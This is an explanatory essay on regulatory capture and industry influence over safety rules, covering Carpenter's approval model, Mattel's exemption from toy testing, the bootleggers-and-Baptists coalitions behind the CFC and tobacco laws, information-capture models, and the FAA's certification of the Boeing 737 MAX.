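The regulator in the model must decide when to stop reviewing a product, such as a new drug. Delay angers patients and the manufacturer. But approving a dangerous drug damages the regulator's reputation for protecting the public, and a later recall does not repair it. As test results arrive, the regulator revises its estimate of the danger and becomes more certain of that estimate. It approves the drug when the estimate falls to a threshold, which starts strict and loosens as there is less left to learn.

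The regulator starts out less uncertain about a firm that has submitted many products, so that firm faces a looser threshold. Carpenter proved that this advantage can outweigh a bad record, up to a point, so a familiar firm whose products are more dangerous than average can get approval sooner than a firm the regulator does not know.

In the model, firms that enter a market early also have an advantage, because pressure for approval comes mainly from patients who have no treatment. Suppose 100,000 people have a disease and the first drug cures 60 percent of them, or 60,000 people. A second drug that cures 90 percent of the remaining 40,000 would help only 36,000 more, so the regulator has less reason to hurry even though the drug is better. This benefits large firms if they tend to enter new markets first, as some evidence on drug companies suggests they do.

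This model is a strong alternative to capture for licenses and product approvals. It is less useful for explaining how strict a dust limit should be, and the fixed cost of compliance more simply explains any advantage large textile mills had. The model also takes the flow of applications as given, but a small firm that expects a long review may never apply.

Learning and capture can also occur together. In the model, political influence is worth more to a firm that enters a market early. A researcher could separate the two by comparing firms with similar political influence but different numbers of past applications. If familiarity explains the advantage, a small firm with a long record should do about as well as a large firm with the same record.

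### Lead paint and toy testing

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced 276 recalls of children's products, including toys, in 2007, well above the number in earlier years. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009) report that the great majority of the toy recalls were for lead and that almost all of the recalled toys were made in China. Mattel accounted for six of the recalls, which covered more than 2 million toys, according to Claims Journal's *Large Toy Maker Mattel Exempt from U.S. Third-Party Safety Test* (2009). Mattel and its Fisher-Price brand later agreed to pay a $2.3 million penalty but denied knowingly breaking the law, according to CPSC's *Mattel, Fisher-Price to Pay $2.3 Million Civil Penalty*.

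The recalls helped persuade Congress to act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Consumer Product Safety Modernization Act* (2007) combined a ban on lead in children's products with mandatory third-party testing, and Congress enacted both in the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008. The law required manufacturers to have independent laboratories test their children's products, but it made an exception for "firewalled" laboratories, which a company owns but must insulate from its own influence.

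In 2009 the CPSC approved seven Mattel laboratories, the first to qualify for the exception. The agency later voted unanimously to approve two more while small companies were struggling with the cost of testing, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. Mattel still had to test its toys, but it did not have to pay an outside laboratory. Outside tests could cost hundreds to thousands of dollars per product, according to *CPSC Exempts Mattel from Toy Testing Requirement*, a law firm's summary of Associated Press reporting. A $1,000 test adds a fifth of a cent per toy if a company makes 500,000 of them, but $5 if it makes 200. Mattel's recalls had helped bring about the law, but the law placed a heavier burden on small makers that had never sold a toy with lead paint.

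Congress gave small manufacturers some relief in August 2011 through Public Law 112-28. The relief applied to manufacturers that sold at most $1 million of consumer products a year, and to a given product only if they made no more than 7,500 units of it a year. The CPSC had to find cheaper ways for these manufacturers to test, or exempt them if it found none. They still needed outside tests for lead paint and several other serious hazards.

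As a working standard, outside testing serves the public if the harm it prevents is worth more than the tests cost. By this standard, the case for testing is much stronger for a toy that sells in the hundreds of thousands than for a batch of 200 wooden animals.

The exception for company laboratories was harmful only if those laboratories catch fewer dangerous toys than independent ones. A CPSC spokesman said Mattel had proved that its laboratories were free of undue corporate influence, and by September 2009 the company had had no further lead recalls. The burden on small makers is easier to criticize, but Congress could have imposed it unintentionally by writing a broad rule soon after a scandal.

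*Industry action and intent.* The evidence here is better than in the cotton dust case, because Mattel reportedly lobbied heavily for the exception. It spent $1 million on federal lobbying on all subjects in 2007. None of this shows that Mattel wanted the testing requirement in order to hurt small competitors. The National Association of Manufacturers complained that the law's lead limits would be "a practical impossibility" for thousands of businesses to meet.

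Mattel probably won a useful clause, but the evidence does not show entry-barrier capture of the law as a whole. The 2011 relief also counts against capture, which requires repeated diversion from the public interest. Carpenter's model offers another explanation for the laboratory approvals, since the CPSC had dealt with Mattel often, though mostly because of its recalls. Other companies had similar requests pending in 2009. If the CPSC treated companies with comparable laboratories and safety records just as favorably, regardless of their political influence, capture would be a less likely explanation for Mattel's approvals.

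## When campaigners and profiting firms want the same rule

A company that supports a safety rule because it expects the rule to hurt its competitors can hardly give that as its reason, so it helps if people with no money at stake want the same rule. The economist Bruce Yandle called such coalitions "bootleggers and Baptists," after two groups that favored laws closing American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked them because their legal competitors had to close for the day.

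### What each side contributes

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle recalls joining a federal anti-inflation agency in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He assumed that regulators chose expensive rules because they knew little economics. He found that many regulators knew quite a bit, and that some industry representatives worried he would get rid of costly rules.

He concluded that regulators were minimizing their own effort and risk of mistakes. A simple, uniform rule leaves them fewer decisions to get wrong and is easier to enforce. For example, petrochemical plants had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack. Suppose a plant has two stacks that each emit 100 tons, and that removing a ton costs $100 at one and $1,000 at the other. Cutting each stack's emissions by half removes 100 tons and costs $55,000. Removing all 100 tons from the cheaper stack would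 cost $10,000.

Industry and labor wanted protection from competition, new technology and losses. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle argued that lasting social regulation develops when both campaigners ("Baptists") and those who profit from the rules ("bootleggers") demand it. The Baptists give politicians a public reason to act, and the bootleggers help pay for the politics. The Baptists also monitor enforcement, so the bootleggers don't have to ask for it.

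A profiting firm usually cares more about the details of a rule than about its aim. Bootleggers would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not a ban on drinking it. Yandle therefore expected these coalitions to produce rules that require a particular technology, treat new plants more strictly than old ones, or exempt existing products. He did not expect them to produce pollution taxes, or standards that let each firm find the cheapest way to comply.

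Yandle's best example is a 1977 requirement that every new coal-fired power plant install scrubbers, which remove sulfur from smoke, even if the plant burned low-sulfur coal. Most environmental groups welcomed it, and so did groups tied to high-sulfur coal in the eastern United States, because a plant that had to buy a scrubber anyway had less reason to pay for cleaner coal from the West. But his own account of regulators offers another explanation, which is that a uniform requirement is easy to check. The form of a rule is better evidence of a firm's influence when a simpler form was available and would have hurt the firm.

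### Allies, silent supporters and impostors

A firm can benefit from a rule that campaigners want without cooperating with them. In the early 1990s, courts and agencies closed more than 5 million acres of federal forest to loggers to protect the northern spotted owl. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres, but lumber prices rose sharply and its first-quarter earnings were 81 percent higher than a year earlier. According to a newspaper report that Yandle quotes, the company employed biologists to look for owl habitat, though not on its own land.

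Other firms pose as campaigners. In 1998, while defending a subsidy for corn-based ethanol, the National Corn Growers Association marked Earth Day by praising the fuel's climate benefits. Yandle described this as bootleggers turning up "in Baptist costumes." A firm can also use a front to fight a rule. *Hiding in the Shadows* describes how the cigarette maker Philip Morris used trade associations and other businesses to fight ingredient disclosure rules in Massachusetts, creating the appearance of broad local opposition.

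In an open alliance, a firm and campaigners both ask legislators to pass a text that they may have negotiated together. This gives researchers the most evidence, because they can compare drafts and interview the negotiators. If a firm profits from a rule without publicly supporting it, the profit may be the only evidence.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are cheap and nontoxic, in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the high-altitude ozone that blocks ultraviolet radiation. At the time, DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

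DuPont promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment, but it also stressed the scientific uncertainty and asked officials to wait two or three years. Companies began dropping CFCs from spray cans anyway, and the government then phased out most of that use. This left American producers with too much capacity, and CFC prices did not rise faster than inflation for more than a decade. When EPA proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped organize an industry alliance to resist them.

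| Date | Science | Substitutes | DuPont's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–75 | An untested theory that CFCs destroy ozone | Plausible candidates, none ready to replace CFCs | Against limits |
| 1980–83 | Forecasts of eventual ozone loss fall to 2–4 percent | Several identified, but too expensive to compete; DuPont stops funding research | Against further limits |
| 1985–86 | Discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, cause disputed | About five years away, given incentives | For a worldwide limit on emissions |
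| September 1987 | Cause of the hole still uncertain | DuPont has restarted research | For the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve production by 2000 |
| March 1988 | Chlorine linked to the hole; losses found over the northern hemisphere | Still in development | For a complete phaseout |

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont changed its position in 1986 largely because it expected to make more money from substitutes. Producers expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of ordinary CFCs, and few companies had the skill to make them. Suppose a company sells 100 million pounds of CFCs at 50 cents a pound and keeps 2 cents of that as profit, making $2 million. If it sold 40 million pounds of a substitute at $3.50 a pound and kept 35 cents, it would make $14 million, before paying for new plants. But customers will not pay $3.50 while another producer offers CFCs for 50 cents,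 so the company needs a rule that binds all producers.

DuPont maintained it had followed the evidence. In its September 1986 statement, it said that current emissions posed no immediate hazard, but that nobody could say what rate of growth was safe. A few months earlier, two of its scientists had modeled the atmosphere and found that growing production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario.

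Profit explains the kind of regulation DuPont wanted better than it explains the timing of its support. CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s, and DuPont had published a list of possible substitutes in 1980, but it opposed limits for the next few years. The main changes by 1986 were the ozone hole, the company's own modeling and the likelihood of strict American regulation. American producers had lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market because of the American phaseout of spray cans, while European companies kept selling, and a treaty would bind the Europeans too. DuPont also wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while EPA wanted ten. *Du Pont*, a case study hostile to the company, quotes DuPont's 1987 testimony that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation."

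DuPont's 1988 decision to phase out CFCs looks more like a response to science. The company announced it within two weeks of the new findings, and one of its officials told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. This may be true, but managers had already considered the commercial side in 1986. One executive also argued that if DuPont did not announce a phaseout first, a rival would do so and get the credit.

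In 1986 DuPont had a head start on substitutes for CFCs, but it did not have a finished product ready to sell once CFCs were banned. People who emphasize profit often say that it had substitutes waiting, and Dialogue Earth notes that it patented a way to make the leading one, HFC-134a, in 1980. But the policy scholar Edward Parson, in a reply that Grist (2011) printed in full, calls the usual story of the substitutes simply erroneous. He wrote that chemists could name a couple of dozen candidates as soon as CFCs came under suspicion, and that the threat of regulation drove their development. The spending figures in Falkner (2005), *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, support Parson. DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and revived the program in 1986. After governments signed the treaty, it committed more than $30 million in 1988 and $45 million in 1989. *Induced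 Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* likewise found that the treaty increased research and invention.

It is harder to show that DuPont shaped the treaty's terms. The 1987 text left out HCFCs, a group of ozone-depleting chemicals. DuPont later planned to meet up to 40 percent of demand with them, but Falkner attributes the exemption to their smaller effect on ozone. DuPont also lost several later disputes. In 1990 Congress taxed windfall profits on CFCs and scheduled a ban on the most widely used HCFC. Electronics companies, which had bought the most profitable of DuPont's remaining CFCs, learned to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions or to do without cleaning.

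By 2018 the treaty had stopped 99 percent of world production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). The public gained a great deal from this, whatever DuPont's motives were.

### Philip Morris and the tobacco law

In 1996 the FDA issued a rule restricting the sale and marketing of tobacco to minors. Tobacco companies sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court struck the rule down because Congress had not given the agency authority over tobacco. By then Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, had said it was open to some federal regulation.

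Roll Call's *How Philip Morris, Tobacco Foes Tied the Knot* (2004) traces Philip Morris's change of position on regulation to an internal memo of October 1998, when the company faced billions of dollars in lawsuits and falling cigarette sales. In 2001 a public relations consultant said that if other tobacco companies opposed regulation, Philip Morris could distinguish itself as a good corporate citizen. According to UCSF (2005), the company's market research found that 63 percent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe.

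Philip Morris approached health campaigners in 2001. Talks over a bill collapsed in 2003, and each side blamed the other. Senator Mike DeWine's staff then restarted the talks. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids spoke with Philip Morris several times and met its representatives at least once, without telling other health groups. Philip Morris dropped its opposition to the 1996 marketing rule, and the campaigners accepted that only Congress could ban cigarettes or remove all their nicotine. Both sides supported the resulting bill, which failed in 2004 but became law in June 2009 as the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act.

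R.J. Reynolds, Philip Morris's largest rival, called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act." If a smaller brand cannot advertise, it has few ways to win over Marlboro smokers. Philip Morris sold 50.4 percent of American cigarettes in late 2008, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat 'tobacco industry'*. After the bill became law, Reynolds and several other companies challenged the law's marketing rules in court, but Philip Morris did not join them, according to Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks*.

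The law also required new tobacco products to go through FDA review before sale, but exempted those on the market on February 15, 2007, the day sponsors introduced the bill in the 110th Congress (Redhead and Burrows 2008, *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products*). A cutoff date in the past can stop companies from rushing out products to beat a deadline, but this law partly undid that benefit by also sparing some products introduced up to 21 months after it took effect. Joel Nitzkin of the American Association of Public Health Physicians, quoted by Landman, objected that the bill protected existing cigarettes while making it harder to sell newer products that might be less harmful.

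The cutoff date mattered most for electronic cigarettes, which hardly anyone sold in 2007. When the FDA extended the law to them in 2016, nearly all of them had arrived too late for the exemption. Companies applied to sell more than 26 million products, counting each flavor and strength separately. By July 2025 the FDA had authorized 39 e-cigarette products, all from four companies. One was NJOY, which Philip Morris's parent company, Altria, had bought in 2023. The authorization requirement was a severe barrier to entry for companies that obeyed it, but unauthorized disposable e-cigarettes, mostly from China, took a large part of the market.

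By Altria's figures, Philip Morris's share of the cigarette market had slipped to about 46 percent by 2024, although it might have fallen further if rivals had been free to advertise. Cigarette smoking also declined, from 20.6 percent of adults in 2009 to about 11 percent in 2023, according to the federal government's health survey. The law may have contributed, but a large federal tax increase also took effect in 2009, and many smokers later switched to e-cigarettes.

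Critics also worried that the law exempted menthol while banning flavors such as strawberry and chocolate. About 70 percent of the cigarettes smoked by African Americans contained menthol. The National African American Tobacco Prevention Network dropped its support for the bill in 2008, partly over this exemption (*NAATPN Withdraws Support for FDA Tobacco Legislation*, 2008). The FDA could still ban menthol by regulation and proposed to do so in 2022, but the government withdrew the proposal in January 2025.

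### Could any case count against the theory?

Yandle wrote of bootleggers and Baptists that "they are everywhere," and Dudley called the phenomenon universal in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018). This weakens the theory if it means someone can always find a suitable pair of campaigners and profiting firms. Noll gave a similar warning about looking for winners.

Yandle's claim that lasting social regulation needs both groups is easier to test. A possible counterexample is the ban on smoking on airliners. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) reports that Congress imposed the ban on short flights in 1988, extended it to longer ones in 1989 and completed it in 2000, despite vehement opposition from the tobacco industry. Defenders of the theory could count the airlines, which had less ash to clean up, as bootleggers only if the airlines had worked for the ban. Requiring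 evidence of such work in every case would better protect the theory from special pleading.

Yandle's predictions about the form of rules did only moderately well here. The tobacco law's exemption for existing products fits them. The ozone treaty fits less well, because it limited quantities and let users choose their own substitutes, which allowed the electronics industry to avoid relying on DuPont. Yandle accepts that a simple limit on output can also be a success for bootleggers, as with the owls, but this leaves few kinds of rule that would count against his theory.

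Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* notes that voters do not appear in the 1983 article. They were important in the tobacco case. According to Barker's *Thank You for Regulating* (2009), Philip Morris's lobbyists tried to win over Republicans by showing them polls in which suburban swing voters favored FDA regulation. A politician who wanted those votes had a reason to support the bill even without help from Philip Morris.

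### What a profiting supporter proves

Lancieri and Zingales propose a "screaming test." If a rule that is supposed to protect consumers works, it should hurt the industry a little, so a lack of complaints suggests that the rule is ineffective or helps incumbents. DuPont's case is a warning against relying on this test, because by 1991 the company was urging EPA to speed up the CFC phaseout, which worked. The test also gives no clear answer for tobacco, because Reynolds complained and Philip Morris did not.

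A firm's motive does not show whether a rule is good, but it is a reason to check the details, especially whether the firm changed them. Givel (2005), in *Philip Morris' FDA Gambit*, compared the 2004 tobacco bill with principles the company had drawn up in 1999 and found the bill compatible with almost all of them. But a company can also write its principles to fit what it expects Congress to accept, so the match does not show that Philip Morris shaped the bill. Comparing rival bills is more informative, and Redhead and Burrows describe several.

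| Bill | Supporters | Who could ban cigarettes or remove all nicotine |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, 2002 | Health groups | The FDA, after a two-year review by Congress |
| Davis and McIntyre, 2003 | Philip Morris | Only Congress |
| Compromise, 2004 | Both | Only Congress |

On this point the compromise followed the bill Philip Morris preferred, and Roll Call's reporting confirms that the campaigners gave way. This is good evidence of influence, though Congress might have kept the power to impose a ban for itself anyway. It is weaker evidence of harm, since the FDA had said in 1996 that a ban was unrealistic, partly because more than 40 million addicted people would need help. Even Glantz and colleagues, who sharply criticize the law, do not think this concession gave the industry a fundamental long-term advantage.

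They object more to the procedures for making new rules. The FDA has to consider whether a standard is technically achievable and whether it would create a black market, and they expected these requirements to lead to years of lawsuits. They also object to the nonvoting seats that tobacco companies and growers received on the agency's scientific advisory committee. These terms could have weakened regulation more than barring the FDA from banning cigarettes did, but the FDA has similar requirements and nonvoting industry members in other areas.

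Barker called an earlier version of the bill capture and advised Congress not to pass it without removing the industry's influence. That judgment is too strong if the alternative was no law, which would have left the FDA with no authority over cigarettes. It is better to compare the law with what campaigners could have won on their own. Glantz and colleagues thought the 2008 election had made a stronger law possible, while the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids had watched bills fail for years and thought this was the best it could get. The law is a plausible case of weak capture if Glantz and colleagues were right, but if the Campaign was right, getting any law depended partly on accepting Philip Morris's support.

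## Regulators that depend on industry for information

The 2009 tobacco law gave the FDA power to keep new tobacco products off the market, but the agency relies largely on manufacturers' data when deciding whether to do so. Safety regulators often depend on industry for information in this way. An industry can gain influence through information capture, either because officials know too little about its products or because it sends them more material than they can read.

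### The price of an agency's silence

Stigler explained why an industry would want favors from the government, but not how an agency could grant them without the legislature noticing. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole proposed a model in which the agency can do so because it sometimes knows things about a firm that the legislature does not.

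Suppose a legislature wants a firm to build something, and will repay the firm's costs plus a fee. The project would cost a high-cost firm $100 million and a low-cost firm $96 million, and only the firm knows which it is. Either can save money by working harder, but needs $e²/20 million to compensate for the effort of saving $e million. If the legislature asks a high-cost firm to save $10 million, the final cost is $90 million and the fee has to be $5 million.

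A low-cost firm can pretend to be a high-cost one. It then has to save only $6 million to reach a final cost of $90 million. The effort costs it $1.8 million, so it keeps the remaining $3.2 million of the fee as rent.

The agency sometimes discovers the firm's true costs. It can prove what it found or hide it, but it cannot invent evidence. If it proves that the firm is low-cost, the legislature lowers the fee and the rent disappears. The firm would therefore spend up to $3.2 million for the agency's silence. Cash bribes are illegal, and a substitute, such as the promise of a later job, may be worth less to the official than it costs the firm. If every $2 the firm spends is worth $1 to the official, the largest favor it can offer is worth $1.6 million to the official.

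One remedy is to reward the agency with at least $1.6 million whenever it proves that a firm is low-cost. The legislature still gains, because each proof saves it $3.2 million. The other remedy is to make the agency's silence less valuable by asking high-cost firms to save less.

| Savings asked of a high-cost firm | Fee | Rent a low-cost firm keeps if the agency is silent | Reward needed | Total cost if the firm is high-cost |
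|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 95 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 95.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Asking for savings of $6 million instead of $10 million halves the value of silence, but the project costs $0.8 million more whenever the firm is high-cost. Laffont and Tirole concluded that a legislature worried about capture should accept some of this waste. An inefficient rule may therefore be a precaution against capture rather than a result of it. They also concluded that interest groups have more power when they gain from keeping the legislature ignorant than when they gain from informing it.

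In safety regulation, the hidden fact is usually a hazard, and an agency that stays silent saves the firm the cost of fixing it. The first remedy is harder to apply here because an official can prove a firm's costs with its accounts, but an engineer who suspects that a design is dangerous may have only a judgment to report. Outsiders also can't tell whether a silent agency is doing the firm a favor or has found nothing.

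### More than anyone can read

In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), law professor Wendy Wagner argued that participants can also gain control over a rule by submitting so much technical material that others cannot keep up. Agencies have to consider the comments they receive, and a company that later sues may lose an argument it did not raise in time. Its lawyers therefore have good reason to submit everything.

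Suppose companies add 5,000 pages to the record of a proposed rule. A specialist who reads 25 pages an hour needs 200 hours, or five 40-hour weeks, to read them all. A trade association with ten specialists can finish in half a week, but a campaign group with one has to ignore every other rule for five weeks. If the group drops out, officials hear mainly from the industry, even though the record is open to everyone.

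Companies can gain this kind of influence without favors or secrecy, and perhaps without planning to, which makes it hard to fit to Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. For example, a company that submits 5,000 pages out of legal caution has not tried to exclude anyone. Studies of public comments can show who took part, but proving intent would require evidence that the company added material to wear others out. Limits on the length of submissions would help whether or not the company intended this.

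### What closeness can buy

*The Benefits of Capture* (Reiss, 2012) argues that critics of close relations between regulators and industry consider only the drawbacks. Companies have information that nobody else has, and they are more willing to share it with a friendly regulator. Cooperation can also improve compliance and help officials avoid harmful side effects.

Her main example comes from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation safety. Since 1975 the FAA has waived penalties for airlines and their staff when they report safety problems, except in cases such as criminal behavior. In 2001 it promised by regulation not to use the reports for punishment or release them under the Freedom of Information Act. One researcher counted about 900,000 reports.

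The waiver works like the second remedy in Laffont and Tirole's model, although a critic could also call it a gift to the airlines. An airline that faces a $1 million fine for a fault could save that amount by hiding it, and the waiver removes this incentive. Fatal accidents became much rarer over the same decades, but Reiss does not credit the program with the decline, because many other things changed too.

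She also gives an example of harmful closeness. In 2007 many Southwest Airlines planes were found to violate an FAA safety directive, and some had fatigue cracks. An FAA inspector had apparently warned of the cracks as early as 2003, but the supervising inspector was close to Southwest's senior managers and nothing happened. FAA staff also told the airline about inspections in advance.

Reiss uses "capture" for any very close relationship between a regulator and an industry, so she can write about its benefits. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, the reporting program is capture only if it harmed the public, but the Southwest case is a good candidate. Reiss's advice to study when closeness helps and when it hurts is sound under either definition.

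*Regulatory capture and quality* (Tai, 2016) formally models an industry that can spend money to shift an official's preferences. Some of this spending only wins sympathy, but some also produces useful information. The chance of winning the official over gives the industry a reason to produce more of that information. In this model, a legislature therefore does best with an official who starts out more opposed to the industry than the legislature is but can be persuaded by good information.

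### Boeing employees who work for the FAA

The FAA's certification of the Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented recent case of a safety regulator depending on a company for information. A 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and another crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing 157. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation and blamed the FAA's weak oversight on "regulatory capture."

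A manufacturer must show that a new aircraft meets federal safety standards, and the FAA must find that it does. Under delegated certification, the manufacturer's own employees make many of these findings on the FAA's behalf. The FAA has used some form of delegation for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries use it too. The manufacturer's engineers know the product best, and the FAA could not afford to employ enough engineers to replace them.

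The FAA created the current system in 2005 and fully introduced it in 2009. Under the old system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who regularly dealt with a contact at the agency. Now Boeing appoints and manages the engineers, who deal with the FAA through Boeing's managers. One engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that engineers used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

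By 2019 Boeing had about 1,500 of these authorized representatives. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, roughly one for every 33 representatives, and 24 of the staff were engineers. An international panel that reviewed the certification found that the office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft program, some of them new engineers with little experience.

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 percent. That share was not unusual, since four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft in 2018. Which tasks the FAA delegated matters more than how many, because the system was meant to delegate routine work and leave new or critical designs to the agency.

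### What reached the FAA about MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. In some maneuvers this tended to push the nose up, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control.

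Boeing had a strong financial reason to keep MCAS from attracting attention. It had agreed to cut the price of each MAX sold to Southwest by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the previous model. Southwest had ordered 200 and had an option on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing $200 million to nearly $400 million on that contract alone. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, avoiding that loss was part of the value to Boeing of keeping information hidden.

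| Date | What happened at Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic" | Nothing, as far as the committee could find |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim | MCAS by name, presented as a change to speed trim |
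| December 2015 | An authorized representative asked whether one faulty sensor could mislead MCAS | Not the concern |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act more strongly at low speeds | FAA test pilots knew, but the offices responsible for pilot training and for overseeing Boeing did not |
| June 2016 | A representative questioned repeated activation after a test flight | Not the concern |

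The simulator result is the most serious omission, since federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. At least four authorized representatives knew of the result. Boeing told the committee it had no duty to share the documents containing it.

According to notes of the 2013 meeting, the wording about speed trim was chosen because there might be "a greater certification and training impact" if Boeing emphasized that MCAS was new. An authorized representative agreed to the plan. Boeing replied that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS, by name and as a new system. That is a fair answer to the charge that Boeing hid MCAS's existence, but the FAA also needed to know what the system could do. After the first crash, an FAA review concluded that an independent reader could not have understood the whole system from Boeing's safety assessment.

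On the day Boeing managers approved the redesign of MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not determine whether the pilot knew, and wrote that it was difficult to know whether Boeing's omissions were deliberate deception or poor judgment.

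The FAA also gave up a chance to examine MCAS. In April 2015 it decided to keep responsibility for approving the safety analysis that covered the software. Boeing submitted a revised version in November 2016, and the next month the FAA accepted it and delegated approval to Boeing.

### When FAA managers overruled FAA engineers

In other disputes, the FAA had the facts, but its managers rejected their own engineers' advice. One dispute concerned protecting the cable that moves the 737 MAX's rudder from engine fragments. In 1989, fragments from an exploding engine cut the hydraulic lines of a DC-10, and 112 people died when it crash-landed in Iowa. Manufacturers must take precautions against such damage. At least six FAA specialists refused to accept Boeing's method for showing that the MAX's rudder cable met this requirement, and a review panel agreed with them in January 2017. Managers certified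 the aircraft anyway, against the advice of at least 18 FAA officials, including 13 technical experts.

Another dispute involved the Boeing 787, whose wings are largely carbon fiber and so need protection from lightning. Boeing removed copper foil from part of the wing and built about 40 sets of wings without it before the FAA had approved the change. On February 22, 2019, the FAA office overseeing Boeing rejected the change because it increased the risk of igniting fuel. Boeing appealed, and a week later FAA managers reversed the decision. One FAA official thought Boeing had built the wings early so that a refusal would be too expensive. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee that manufacturers could build what they liked at their own financial risk but could not deliver it without approval.

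In a third case, an FAA engineer proposed enclosing the 787's lithium batteries in steel during the plane's certification. According to testimony by Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, managers left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who decided the enclosure was unnecessary. In January 2013 two batteries burned or smoked. The FAA grounded the fleet and then required a steel container.

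The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure acknowledges that managers have the right to overrule their experts. Some managers may have had good technical reasons for doing so. The committee chose these cases because they went badly or caused protest. A fairer sample would also include disputes in which managers backed their engineers against Boeing.

An FAA staff survey provides broader but still uncertain evidence. Of the respondents in the certification service, 56 percent said outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. But only a quarter of the safety staff responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so.

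### Testing a mechanism: the Vioxx example

*Mechanisms of Regulatory Capture* (2024), by Eva Heims and Sophie Moxon, offers a way to examine such claims. It tests allegations that industry influence explains the FDA's handling of the painkiller Vioxx by asking how that influence would have worked and then looking for evidence that it did. Showing that a company gained from a bad outcome is not enough without evidence of the steps that connect the two.

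The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in 1999. In 2000 a trial of about 8,000 patients found roughly four times as many heart attacks among those taking Vioxx as among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The FDA did not get the results onto the label until April 2002, and Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004 after another trial confirmed the danger.

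Capture could explain the two-year delay, but so could honest uncertainty about naproxen or a lack of legal power. If the FDA was captured, its records should show officials yielding to pressure from Merck to drop a warning they believed in. If it was uncertain, the records should show reviewers taking the naproxen theory seriously before Merck pressed it on them. If it lacked power, they should show officials asking for a strong warning and then having to negotiate with Merck. The last possibility deserves particular attention because the FDA could not order a company to change a label until Congress gave it that authority in 2007. In 2001 it proposed a more prominent warning than the one Merck eventually accepted.

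### Capture, deception or delegation by law

The same method helps with the 737 MAX, because capture, deception and a decision by Congress to delegate would each have left different evidence.

Deception, or at least selective disclosure, is the best explanation in the MCAS case. Officials who did not know about the simulator test could not have ignored it as a favor to Boeing. In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with the Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022, but the verdict does not show that the FAA had received full information. Deception cannot explain everything, however, because the FAA's own test pilots knew of the redesign and did not tell their colleagues.

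Delegation explains why nobody at the FAA noticed what was missing. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the agency discovers the firm's secret and then decides whether to report it. In this case, Boeing's own employees made the discoveries, so the company did not need to offer them anything for their silence. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who answered perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Even so, several representatives raised the right questions inside the company.

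Congress bears some responsibility for this arrangement, but federal law lets the FAA choose which tasks to delegate and did not require it to delegate the review of MCAS. A 2012 law told the FAA to work with industry on improving certification, and the agency responded partly by expanding delegation. The committee that advised it had co-chairs from the FAA and Boeing. Industry thus helped design its own oversight, as Congress had asked. This would be evidence of capture if Boeing had obtained changes it knew would weaken safety, but the company's influence on the advice does not prove that it did.

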